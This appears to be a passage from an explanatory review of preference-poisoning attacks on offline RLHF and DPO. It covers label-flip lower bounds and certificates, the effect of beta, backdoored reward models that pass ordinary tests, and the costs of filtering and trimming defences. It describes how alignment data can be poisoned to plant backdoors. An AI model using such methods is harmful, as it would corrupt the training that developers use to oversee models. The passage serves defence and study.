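Nika and colleagues leave attacks that only reverse existing labels to future work. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyze them for log-linear DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. The gradient of the loss describes how strongly, and in what direction, the data push the policy's parameters. Reversing one label changes the gradient by beta times the difference between the two responses' features, and this change is the same throughout training. To make a target policy the solution, the attacker must reverse labels whose combined effect cancels the clean data's gradient at that target.

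This gives a simple lower bound. If features have a length of at most 1, one reversed label can shift the gradient by at most 2β, so

number of flips ≥ (length of the clean gradient at the target − tolerance) / 2β

With a gradient of length 40, no tolerance and beta at 0.1, the attacker must reverse at least 200 labels. The bound is also a robustness certificate, a proof that no attack of a given size can succeed. In this example, an annotator who controls 150 labels cannot produce the target policy, whichever labels they pick.

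The true number of flips needed may be much higher, because the bound assumes that every flipped label has the largest possible effect and that all the effects point exactly toward the attacker's target. Since the attacker can only use pairs already in the data, some targets may be impossible to reach with any number of flips. The certificate also covers only one target at a time, so developers would need to know what behavior to guard against.

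Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower beta made attacks more effective, even though it shrinks the gradient from poisoned pairs. It also shrinks the gradient from clean pairs, so the two reductions largely cancel out. The remaining effect can help the attacker because clean pairs resist less strongly. If the target policy reverses a clean preference by a log ratio of 10, that pair resists with 73 percent of its maximum strength when beta is 0.1 and nearly all of it when beta is 1.

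Yang and colleagues show that reversing a label has the same kind of fixed effect on a reward model that is linear in its features. So for these simple models, the analysis gives no general reason to expect either method to be easier to poison. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) treats the two methods as having the same optimal policy, so its bounds on the smallest successful attack apply to both.

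They find that an attack can require much smaller changes to the labels when the reward model has few features compared with the number of pairs. Many different sets of labels then produce the same reward model, so the smallest set of changes that works may be far smaller than the attacker's first choice. This is a drawback of simple reward models, although in theory they can also learn what annotators want from fewer honest comparisons. The proofs assume that the attacker can change the probability of each label by any amount, as if many annotators had judged every pair. With one label per pair, the attacker can only reverse it or leave it alone, so the amount of change required may be different.

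### Defences and their cost

Testing a reward model before policy training can reveal a preference for long answers, but is much less likely to reveal a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models ranked ordinary test pairs as well as clean models did, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing unusual. Searching the data for harmful prompts doesn't expose the poisoning either, because safety datasets contain such prompts by design.

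Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to find the poisoned comparisons with three kinds of filter developed mainly for image classifiers. The first flags examples with unusual internal representations, the second those with unusual gradients, and the third those with a high loss. None caught most of the poisoned comparisons. Removing the 10 percent of examples with the lowest loss instead caught about 60 percent of the selected comparisons but missed most of the random ones. A developer would therefore need to know the type of attack to choose the right filter.

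The three researchers who derived the lower bound on flips also propose a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It ranks pairs by how much reversing their labels would change the gradient, rather than trying to identify which pairs were poisoned. Developers can calculate this change before training and without knowing which labels are correct. The first version removes the K highest-ranked pairs, where K is the largest number of labels the developer thinks an attacker could have reversed. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

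Removing pairs can discard useful data, because most of them may be clean. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and the attacker can reverse 100 labels. The 100 most influential pairs have a total effect of 150, and the next one has an effect of 1.2. Without a defence, the attack can shift the average gradient by at most 150/1,000, or 0.15. After trimming those 100 pairs, the attack can shift it by at most 100 × 1.2/900, or about 0.13, but losing the trimmed pairs could shift it by up to 0.27 more. The total is 0.40, so the simplest version of the guarantee is weaker than the one for undefended DPO. This is true for any dataset, because the bound on the shift from losing the trimmed pairs already includes the full effect of the most influential pairs. Trimming can still work well if a model would learn nearly the same preferences from the remaining pairs as from the full dataset.

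The main tests used log-linear policies and 160,000 training pairs from a collection of Reddit answers, with 30 percent of the labels reversed. The experimenters measured how far each policy was from one trained with DPO on clean data, using the KL divergence over 100 candidate responses per prompt. When the attack reversed the labels on the most influential pairs, the divergence was 0.155 with ordinary DPO, 0.064 with the softer version and 0.018 with full trimming. The defence removes these same pairs, so the test was unusually favourable to it.

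The defence helped much less when the attack aimed for a particular target policy. With only a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the divergence was 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it to 0.118. In tests on three datasets, the penalized defences beat ordinary DPO when the attacker could reverse 20 to 30 percent of the labels. With smaller attacks, the bias from the defence could do more harm than the attack. Most of the successful backdoors in the experiments with language models needed no more than 5 percent of the data, so trimming might introduce bias for little benefit against an attack of that size.
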